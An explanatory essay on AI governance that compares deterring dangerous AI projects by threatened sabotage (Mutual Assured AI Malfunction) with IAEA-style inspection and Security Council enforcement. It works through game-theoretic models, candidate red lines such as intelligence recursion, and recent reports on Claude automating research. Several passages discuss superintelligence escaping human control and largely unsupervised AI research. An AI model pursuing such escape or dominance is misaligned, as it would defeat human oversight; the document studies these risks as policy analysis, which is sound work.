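# Deterring dangerous AI projects by threat of sabotage instead of institutional enforcement

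## Enforcement by an agency and enforcement by threat

Deterrence by threat of sabotage is a proposed way for states to stop one another from building dangerous artificial intelligence. A state that fears a rival's AI project would warn that it will damage the project, by cyberattack or physical attack, if the work goes past a certain point. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave the idea its best-known form and its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The main alternative is an international agency that would inspect AI projects and report violations to the United Nations Security Council, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

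Both approaches depend on how companies make their most capable models, known as frontier models. In a training run, which can last for months, many specialised chips process text and other data while software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say this requires many thousands of advanced chips. Developers keep these chips together in data centres, and the hardware costs billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that it also gives off too much heat for developers to put it underground easily. Such a building can be inspected or hit by a missile. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. If frontier training came to need far fewer chips, inspectors and saboteurs would both have more trouble finding it.

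### From inspection to the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons and obliges them to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that no state diverts civilian nuclear material to bombs. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it. The Board also reports the breach to all members of the agency, to the UN General Assembly and, in what is called a referral, to the Security Council.

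This process involves a good deal of choice in practice, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes it as "clear, straightforward, and automatic" in theory. The Board is a political body, and another Arms Control Association article notes that the Statute neither defines noncompliance nor gives the Board criteria for finding it. Governments can therefore read the same inspection report and vote differently on it. In Iran's case, the Board has also voted separately on the finding and the referral. In the first round, it found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and referred it in February 2006, according to the news site MyJoyOnline.

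The agency can impose some penalties itself. The Board can curtail technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These penalties are little threat to a state that built its programme without the agency's help. Heavier measures have to come from the Security Council, which under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter can determine that a threat to the peace exists, impose binding sanctions and authorise military force.

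### The veto

Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto, but a single "no" from one of them defeats the proposal. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one paragraph of Article 52, on settlement through regional bodies. The requirement does not apply to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or an ally.

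The two referrals of Iran to the UN Security Council show how much enforcement depends on the Council's permanent members. After the 2006 referral, the Council required Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency, and it passed a succession of sanctions resolutions when Iran failed to do so (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). No permanent member vetoed them. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran again. Russia and China voted against, and Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, judged concrete action by the Council unlikely for that reason.

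Eight days later Russia and China also vetoed a related measure, a one-year extension for the panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran. Eleven members had voted for it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The Council did meet on the referral in October, but Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. The inspectors and the Board had done their part in both rounds, but by the second, two permanent members were no longer willing to let the Council act.

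The difficulty is greater for AI because the states most likely to break an agreement on frontier development hold vetoes themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies the United States and China as the countries at the forefront, and both are permanent members of the Security Council. The nuclear system never had to solve this problem, because the NPT recognises the five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states and does not oblige them to accept safeguards. A useful AI agreement would have to bind at least two of them. An AI agency on the IAEA model could still refer a smaller state to the Council if it had no protector there, but the United States or China would veto a case against itself.

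### Deterrence and its vocabulary

Under enforcement by threat, a state acts without the agency or the Council. Its intelligence services watch foreign AI projects, and its leaders decide whether one has become too dangerous. If they decide it has, they threaten to sabotage it, and they carry out the threat if the rival state continues the project.

Strategists have a settled vocabulary for this. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive. The deterring state draws a red line, meaning the action that will bring a response, and attaches a threat to it. For the threat to work, several things have to hold:

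- The other side cannot reach its goal without crossing the red line.
- The deterring state can see when someone crosses the line, and can explain beforehand where it lies.
- The other side believes that the deterring state has both the means to respond and the will to bear the consequences.
- The threatened cost outweighs what the other side hopes to gain, and its leaders take costs and benefits into account at all.

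MIRI uses Taiwan as an example. The United States tries to deter a Chinese invasion by threatening possible military intervention and severe economic damage, and the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack. The US keeps its exact response vague, but an invasion fleet is easy to recognise. It is much harder to say what the equivalent of the fleet would be for AI.

A threat can deter by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invader would probably lose. Deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening harm beyond the action's failure, so that even a successful aggressor would end up worse off. Economic sanctions are the usual example. A state that threatens to corrupt a rival's AI training runs until they produce nothing useful is practising denial. If it threatens the rival's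 wider economy or armed forces, that is punishment. MIRI notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, provided that the deterring state can make the project fail.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power, unlike a pre-emptive attack, which answers an assault that is about to happen. Rendall and colleagues observe that states have gone to war before because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

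A threat of sabotage is a threat of preventive attack, so MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely, even though its name invites the comparison. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side promises to retaliate after the other has struck. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that their scheme works differently, since states would disrupt a project once they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They call this "preemption", but in the stricter usage most such sabotage would be preventive, because a training run is not an attack. They argue, however, that a bid for total dominance through AI could count as an act of war.

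### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They write about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system and controlled it could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of it could destroy them, so the rivals have a reason to stop the project either way. Under MAIM, other states respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a proposal and a description of the present, because they consider frontier projects already fairly easy to spy on and damage. They write that the dynamic "stabilizes the strategic landscape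 without lengthy treaty negotiations", and that states need only recognise the position they are in. They argue that "[w]ithout the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", and they expect a voluntary moratorium to collapse because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

The claim about negotiations applies only to the bare situation in which rivals know that they can wreck each other's projects. To keep that situation from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measures that states would have to discuss, including a clear order of escalation, inspections, and formal understandings against hardening data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja later made this distinction explicit, writing that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope that the standoff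 will delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to verifiable arrangements.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that treaties without force behind them will fail, but they name no agreement that failed for this reason. One of their own precedents, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, fits the prediction awkwardly. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The treaty lasted for three decades. Each side watched the other with its own satellites, and neither threatened to bomb the other's radars in the event of a breach. Still, each could have answered cheating by building more missiles, so the treaty did not rest on goodwill alone. The precedent suggests that an agreement between great powers needs some expected penalty for breaking it, but not that the penalty has to be an attack.

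### The two chains compared

| | Agency chain | Threat chain |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects | Inspectors with agreed access | Rival states' intelligence services |
| Who judges | A board of member states, by vote | Each rival's leaders, on their own |
| Who acts | The Security Council, through member states | Any rival with the means |
| Who can block | Any permanent member, by veto | Nobody by vote; the target may harden its project or threaten to retaliate |

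The last two rows matter most. One unwilling permanent member is enough to prevent action in the agency chain, while one willing state is enough to cause it in the threat chain. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The agency chain will tend to fail by letting real violations pass, and each added veto makes this more likely. The threat chain will tend to fail by punishing harmless projects, and this risk grows with the number of states free to act alone. Suppose, for illustration, that five rivals each had a one-in-ten chance of misjudging a harmless project as dangerous, and that their errors were independent. The chance that at least one would be wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Real intelligence services share sources and make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the figure, and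 a state that believed the project dangerous might still decide against attacking.

The chains also differ in what other governments learn. The Board reports a breach to every member of the agency, including those not on the Board. Under enforcement by threat, intelligence usually stays with the state that gathered it, so other governments must take that state's word for what it found.

A state acting alone can also move faster than an agency. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, as Murphy recounts, while the Board took another fifteen months to send the finding to the Security Council.

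### An earlier proposal: a treaty backed by airstrikes

The two methods can be combined, as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in TIME magazine two years before MAIM. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for governments to shut down all large training runs and cap the computing power allowed for any single run, with no exception for militaries. The cap would fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Multinational agreements would keep the work from moving abroad, and governments would track every graphics processing unit (GPU), the main type of AI chip, that anyone sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wanted the members to "be willing to destroy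 a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

MAIM and Yudkowsky's plan both assume that states can find a dangerous data centre and stop the work in it by force. Yudkowsky wanted states to use that force to uphold one rule that would bind them all, and he explicitly rejected framing the matter as a contest between national interests. MAIM starts from that contest and requires no common rule, since each rival uses force to protect itself. Under Yudkowsky's plan a government could, at least in principle, learn from the text of an agreement what would provoke an attack, while under the barest form of MAIM it would have to infer this from its rivals' warnings and behaviour.

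Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, later compared the two approaches as scenarios. They rated the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as middling if states rely on threats of sabotage. They rated both risks as low under a coordinated international halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and their institute favours the halt. They also list the halt as difficult to implement, and say sabotage threats have the advantage of needing only limited cooperation.

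## When a threat of sabotage would stop a state from racing

Sabotage threats need little cooperation between rivals, but they work only if the threatened state decides that racing isn't worth the risk. Racing here means trying to reach superintelligence before anyone else and accepting extra danger to get there sooner. The state has to weigh the value of winning, the harm an attack would do, the chance that the attack would succeed, and what might happen if it holds back while a rival races.

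### Three premises

Hendrycks and colleagues combine two separate claims in MAIM. The descriptive claim is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep any state from completing superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that states should maintain this standoff because it is the safest path available. A person can accept one claim and reject the other. For instance, they might expect sabotage but think the attacks would end in war.

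Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate from December 2025, separates the two claims and breaks the argument into premises. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He treats the United States as the leader and China as the state that would attack. The logic fits any pair of rivals, and he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. The premises are:

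1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power.
2. If China expects this, it attacks American AI development to prevent it.
3. If China attacks, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

The first premise depends on the size of the American lead. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would have little to fear. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubted that either country could pull far ahead, since they were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could become overwhelming through intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,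 Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American policy institute RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive more gradually, in many steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country an absolute advantage. He adds that, according to most reports on their views, Chinese officials also see the competition as gradual.

Delaney's main reservation about the first premise is that even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear warhead. A state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and a few dozen surviving weapons would still deter. The danger that a superintelligence would escape American control supports the premise. Delaney puts the probability that the premise is true at 70 percent.

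The second premise rests on states' concern for their survival. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance not to abuse an overwhelming lead, since other countries could not hold it to the promise afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might make such a promise credible, is somewhat more hopeful. It concedes that reassurance would be difficult if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. If they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, reassurance might keep them from starting a preventive conflict. China might also refrain because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up by stealing American model weights. Delaney's credence in the premise is 60 percent.

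Delaney also gives the third premise a 60 percent chance of being true. He argues that the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about supremacy in AI, and that a settlement in which both countries survived would meet most American aims. Backing down would be easier if China also stopped racing, and he thinks it probably would, because a government frightened enough to attack would likely accept limits on its own AI work. If China attacked while it kept racing, he expects the United States to escalate. American leaders might also refuse to back down for fear of looking weak, or dismiss China's warnings as a bluff, since many of its past "final warnings" led to little action.

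### What Delaney's 25 percent measures

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25 percent for the descriptive claim. Delaney says he treats the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication does not require independence, because his second and third figures are already conditional on the premises before them. The figures do have to be properly conditional, which is hard to ensure when each government acts on what it expects the other to do. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it thinks the United States will escalate. The United States has less reason to race openly if it expects China to attack and expects to back down.

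Delaney sets a modest standard of success, counting the second premise as true if attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. The first two premises alone give a 42 percent chance of such a delay, and the third adds that the United States then gives in. Supporters of deterrence most want a threat that works without an attack, but such a threat would not satisfy the second premise, even though Delaney words his conclusion to cover threats as well as actions. His 25 percent is therefore closer to the chance that China attacks and the United States gives in than to the chance that a threat works without an attack.

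The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the credences behind it. Raising each by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15. Even the higher figure is for a delay of six months or more, while Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a delay of some years. Delaney treats lasting stability as a separate question, and thinks it depends mostly on whether rivals can verify each other's compliance.

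### Whether states should want the standoff

For the normative claim, Delaney compares three outcomes. The confrontation might escalate to nuclear war, or it might lead to a long joint slowdown, which would give researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Or China might not attack, and the United States would race to superintelligence unopposed. People rank these outcomes differently depending on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help with alignment, and how they compare a future shared with China to one that the United States dominates.

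A government that wants the standoff should build its data centres far from cities and military sites, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what it is doing and stop the work without missiles. A government that prefers to race should instead harden its data centres, spread training over many sites and promise severe retaliation for any attack. Delaney considers some measures, including research on alignment and verification, worthwhile in either case.

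Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics compare MAIM with a peace that will not exist. In their view the development of superintelligence itself gives states a reason to attack, and MAIM's procedures would make the attacks more orderly and less likely to start by mistake. That is a fair point against anyone who blames MAIM for all the dangers of the race. It does not settle whether an organised threat is safer than an open race without one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, a paper that opposes racing even on grounds of national self-interest, say that they cannot determine which of the two carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans across all cognitive tasks.)

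### A simple model of the decision

The following model is illustrative. Its numbers are invented and serve only to show how the costs and probabilities interact. A state can race or hold back. Winning the race is worth V. Sabotage succeeds with probability q, in which case the state does not win and loses L. Holding back costs nothing. The expected value of racing is then

(1 − q)V − qL,

and racing stops paying once q exceeds V/(V + L).

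Suppose V is 100. If L is 10, which is close to pure denial, the threshold is 100/110, so sabotage has to succeed about 91% of the time to deter the state. If L is 100, which might include damage to the wider economy, a 50% chance of success is enough. Deterrence depends on what the racing state's leaders believe these values to be, so a capacity for sabotage that they don't suspect won't deter them.

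However, holding back usually has a downside too, because the rival may win. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance of winning while the state holds back, and that the state would lose 100 if it did. Restraint now has an expected value of −20, so racing is worse than restraint only when q exceeds (V + 20)/(V + L). With L at 100, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With L at 10, it is 120/110, which is more than 1, so no probability of sabotage deters the state. Even if an attack were certain to succeed, the state would lose only 10 by racing, compared with an average of 20 by holding back.

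A threat can work in this version only if L is greater than the expected loss from holding back. Reducing that loss by one point therefore does as much to make deterrence possible as increasing the threat by one point. If the state learned that its rival had only a 5 percent chance of winning, the small threat could deter again, but only barely, at a threshold of 0.95. Inspections or its own ability to sabotage the rival might give it that assurance. Barnett and Scher write that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and have enough capacity to sabotage it.

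The result for the small threat assumes that a sabotaged state loses only 10. The threat's effect depends on how a state that raced and failed fares compared with one that never raced. If the attack leaves the state as exposed to its rival as restraint would have, the same 20 percent risk applies, and the total loss is 30. The threshold then falls to 0.92, and assurance about the rival makes little difference, because a rival's victory would hurt the state whether or not it had raced. A real racer would probably fall between these cases, because it would keep some of the research it had done before the attack.

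### Whether sabotage costs more than restraint

Some critics doubt that sabotage would leave a state much worse off than halting its own AI development. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that halting has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its programme either way. MIRI makes a similar argument about a determined rival.

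In the model, the threat of sabotage fails to deter racing if losing the programme costs the state 50 whether it gives the programme up or a rival wrecks it. Racing is then better than halting whenever q, the probability that sabotage works, is below 1, because the state might win and can lose no more than it would give up by halting. Even if sabotage works 99 times in 100, racing has an expected value of −48.5, against −50 for halting.

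The objection depends, though, on a state having to choose between racing and having no programme at all. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can redirect a race. They want states to tie sabotage to especially dangerous methods, above all intelligence recursion, so that the threatened state turns to safer ones. That state can then keep a slower programme. If the slower programme is worth 40, racing stops being worthwhile when q exceeds (V − 40)/(V + L), which is 0.55 for a loss of 10 and 0.3 for a loss of 100. A narrow prohibition therefore makes the same threat more effective, provided that the state's rivals can tell recursion from ordinary research and that the slower programme does not soon alarm them too.

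A state that halts also keeps its chips and staff, which it can use for other work or to start again if its rival cheats, whereas a missile strike would destroy the chips. A state loses less from a cyberattack that spoils one training run and leaves the machines intact, so the objection is most serious for the mildest forms of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage threats are useful against a rival that races anyway. The rival has to spend money on hardening that it could have spent on research, and its decision to harden reveals its intentions. The model partly supports this. With L at 10 and q at 0.9, just below the threshold of 0.91, racing still has a positive expected value. But if the state can try again after each failure and the attempts are independent, it will suffer nine sabotaged attempts on average before it succeeds, and lose 90 to win 100. If each failure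 delays it by six months, it will succeed four and a half years later than it would have without sabotage.

That would be a substantial delay, but it would come from attrition rather than deterrence. Rivals would have had to carry out nine successful attacks while the target neither retaliated nor improved its defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect sabotage to slow AI without stopping it for good. Algorithms and chips can improve without large data centres in known places, and with enough progress developers could pass today's frontier without them too.

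Mazarr notes that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack, so q may also fall as a state nears that point. He recommends hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient. A government that followed this advice would deliberately lower q and weaken the threat that MAIM depends on.

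### Formal models of the race

The simple model treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but in a real race each side responds to the other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two identical countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country reaches AGI and receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of reaching AGI. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents disasters such as loss of control or a war between great powers.

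A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected winnings and pays c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25, so that the gain is 20:

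| | c = 10 (prisoner's dilemma) | c = 30 (coordination game) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 70 for it, 30 for its rival | 50 for it, 10 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

In both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. It will suffer the shared harm either way, so that harm gives it no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model and contrasts it with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed loss from acting. This threshold rises as the damage from retaliation increases. In the AGI race, the threshold does not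 depend on the size of the disaster, because waiting does not make the disaster less likely.

Sabotage could supply the missing penalty, since it falls on the racer alone. Abraham and colleagues give their countries no option to sabotage, but its effect can be added to the payoffs in the table. Suppose that acceleration brought an expected loss of 25 from sabotage, on top of a shared loss of 10. A country that accelerated alone would get 45, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. Against an accelerating rival, it would get 25 by accelerating and 30 by holding back. Any penalty above 20 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a real argument for MAIM, because a large enough private penalty can restrain a state that expects its rival to race, while the shared danger of AI cannot.

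Abraham and colleagues also model a race that runs over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI, and the countries collect interim benefits from ordinary AI. A country receives C if both keep the baseline pace and F if it accelerates alone. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the figures from the left column of the table, the bracket equals 10. If p is 0.9, restraint has to be worth only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If p is 0.5, it has to be worth 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI could arrive at any moment, which is also when MAIM's supporters most need it. The countries can do better if they respond to each other's past behaviour, for example by accelerating permanently once the other has done so. That punishment works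 only if they can detect the breach, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasise verification. They acknowledge that real countries, unlike those in their model, may hold private information or disagree about the risks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. After allowing for the dangers of racing and the doubt that a winner could dominate everyone else, they give each state 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, and they argue that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. But with these payoffs, a state never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing too instead of 0. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter. Even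 a small further penalty on racing would break the tie and make mutual restraint stable, although each state would still race if it expected the other to.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls this situation a trust dilemma. Verification can resolve it by giving each side confidence that the other is holding back, without changing any payoffs. Sabotage instead lowers what a state can expect to gain from racing. A threat of sabotage too weak to stop a state that expects its rival to race might therefore be enough to stop one that can see its rival holding back.

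A second RAND model includes sabotage among the policies states can choose, and its results are less encouraging. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry more unstable. Only a final extension, which adds accumulating risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation. Repeated rounds can help restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues but hurt it in Root's, so supporters of MAIM cannot assume that rivals will learn restraint over time.

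Root's result also shows that MAIM can deter only if states attack projects that cross the line and leave the others alone. If sabotage is a state's best policy whatever its rival does, the rival gains no protection by holding back. In the simple model, with V and L both at 100 and no danger of the rival winning, the probability of sabotage needed to deter racing is 0.5. If a state that holds back still faces a 50 percent chance of sabotage, that threshold rises to 0.75. If rivals sabotage restrained and racing projects equally often, any chance of winning makes racing the better choice.

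## Which AI projects would trigger sabotage, and how rivals would detect them

Rivals can attack only the projects that cross a red line if both sides know where the line is and the rivals can tell when a project has crossed it. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in both respects. Wildeford and Delaney note that the recognised nuclear powers may own warheads without provoking an attack, and that retaliation follows only a launch, which the enemy can see in time and trace to its source. AI research has no moment like a launch, so supporters of MAIM have to declare some stage of the work to be the line.

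### Intelligence recursion as the line

For MAIM's supporters, the main candidate for sabotage is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja exclude research in which AI only assists, and Hendrycks has given a fleet of thousands of AI systems as an example of a recursion. According to MIRI, *Superintelligence Strategy* also names highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities. But a recursion combines the two dangers that worry MAIM's supporters most. It could give one side an overwhelming lead, and it could lead to a loss of control because people would supervise the research very little.

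The line also depends on how far ahead a rival is, because a bigger lead poses more danger to other states, as a defender of MAIM noted in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article. An experiment that could be harmless in a country that trails by a year could be intolerable in one that leads by six months. A government would need to know how good its rival's models were to tell how near the line it was.

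David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, objects that recursion comes too late to serve as the line that triggers sabotage, because once AI systems capable of it are at work, rivals would have no later opportunity to react. Arms-control specialists call the step from permitted activity to a usable weapon "breakout". Here the permitted activity might be ordinary software development by AI agents, and the weapon might be a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. If AI could make that step quickly, rivals would have to watch very closely and respond almost at once, and Abecassis doubts that they could do either.

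A state can also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. Research is well suited to this tactic because it can be automated one task at a time. AI systems might write the code for an experiment, then run it, then interpret the results and propose the next one, while the human researchers do a little less at each stage. A company could even stay formally below the line by keeping a few people to approve decisions that its systems had in effect already made. Wildeford and Delaney ask what level of American AI China would refuse to accept if progress were gradual, and they see no obvious answer.

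A company can get closer to recursion without aiming at it, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. MIRI adds that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can also improve a model after its main training run, through further training or software that lets it act as an agent. A rival that wanted to stop all progress towards recursion would have to object to frontier models in general. However, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states can keep the benefits of safe AI progress while deterring the dangerous kind.

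### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. But in that time a rival has to detect the recursion, which may start well before anyone notices it, its political leaders have to decide to attack, and the attack has to be carried out.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts also routinely apply undefined words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some terms, such as "AGI", are too vague for a threat based on them to work.

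Neither comparison carries over well to AI research. A government loses little by staying well short of attacking the American grid, so it can tolerate not knowing exactly where the line is. An AI company gains commercially from each step towards automated research, and its government may fear falling behind, so both have a reason to find out how far they can go. Legal standards rely on a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable, and both parties have to accept its ruling, whereas under MAIM the rival decides, possibly in secret.

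Hendrycks and Khoja write that if all other communication fails, a state can learn from early acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, meaning the ability to trace an attack to the state behind it. That is true of the damage, since a ruined training run delays a project whoever ruined it, but not of the warning. If engineers blame the failure on a software bug, their government learns nothing about anyone's red line. To send a warning through sabotage, a state would have to let the target know that it was sabotage and roughly what had provoked it.

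Their most promising reply is that the line can change. Governments could clarify it in continuing talks, and if recursion proved too close to superintelligence, inspections could support earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. Inspections would require rivals to give each other access to their facilities, and MIRI doubts that threats of sabotage could secure that access.

### Earlier lines: computing power and chip factories

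MIRI's remedy is to draw the line at physical inputs, either the concentration of computing power in data centres or the fabrication of advanced chips. The options differ in what a rival would have to detect and in how much other activity they would forbid.

| Red line | What a rival would look for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A recursion under way | AI systems doing research without people | Little time left to respond |
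| Models capable of recursion | Internal test results and the use of unreleased models | Every new frontier model comes closer to it |
| Concentrated computing power | Large data centres, their power supply and chip deliveries | The same chips run ordinary services |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Factories and their equipment | Stops harmless AI along with the dangerous kind |

The lines lower in the table are easier to see, but they also forbid more. MIRI accepts that its proposal would delay some benefits of advanced AI, because it would forestall advanced AI altogether instead of deterring one dangerous use of it. The proposal would also weaken deterrence, because a ban on advanced chips would leave a state that chose not to race with hardly any slower programme to fall back on.

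NIPP, an American policy institute, rejects counting and capping altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over its industrial inputs (computing power, chip factories, talent and energy), a kind of competition arms control was never meant for. This is a serious objection to drawing the line for sabotage at chip factories, since a rival would be threatening much of a modern economy. It is weaker if the line is drawn at very large concentrations of computing power, which few organisations need.

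A fixed limit on computing power would become too loose as algorithms improved, though, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a treaty's cap to fall over time. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation during use, without a new training run. If governments relied on threats instead of a treaty, each lowering of the limit would turn some activity that a rival had tolerated into grounds for an attack.

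Concentrated computing power seems the most workable of these options. Rivals can see a large data centre before anyone has trained a model in it, and smaller AI projects could continue. But it is a poor indicator of whether a recursion has begun, which is what MAIM's supporters most want to prevent.

### How close the laboratories are in late 2026

The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In engineering, Claude can work out the method once people supply the goal. It remains much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue, and Anthropic says this weakness is what separates its present systems from one that could design its own successor. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the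 code in the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

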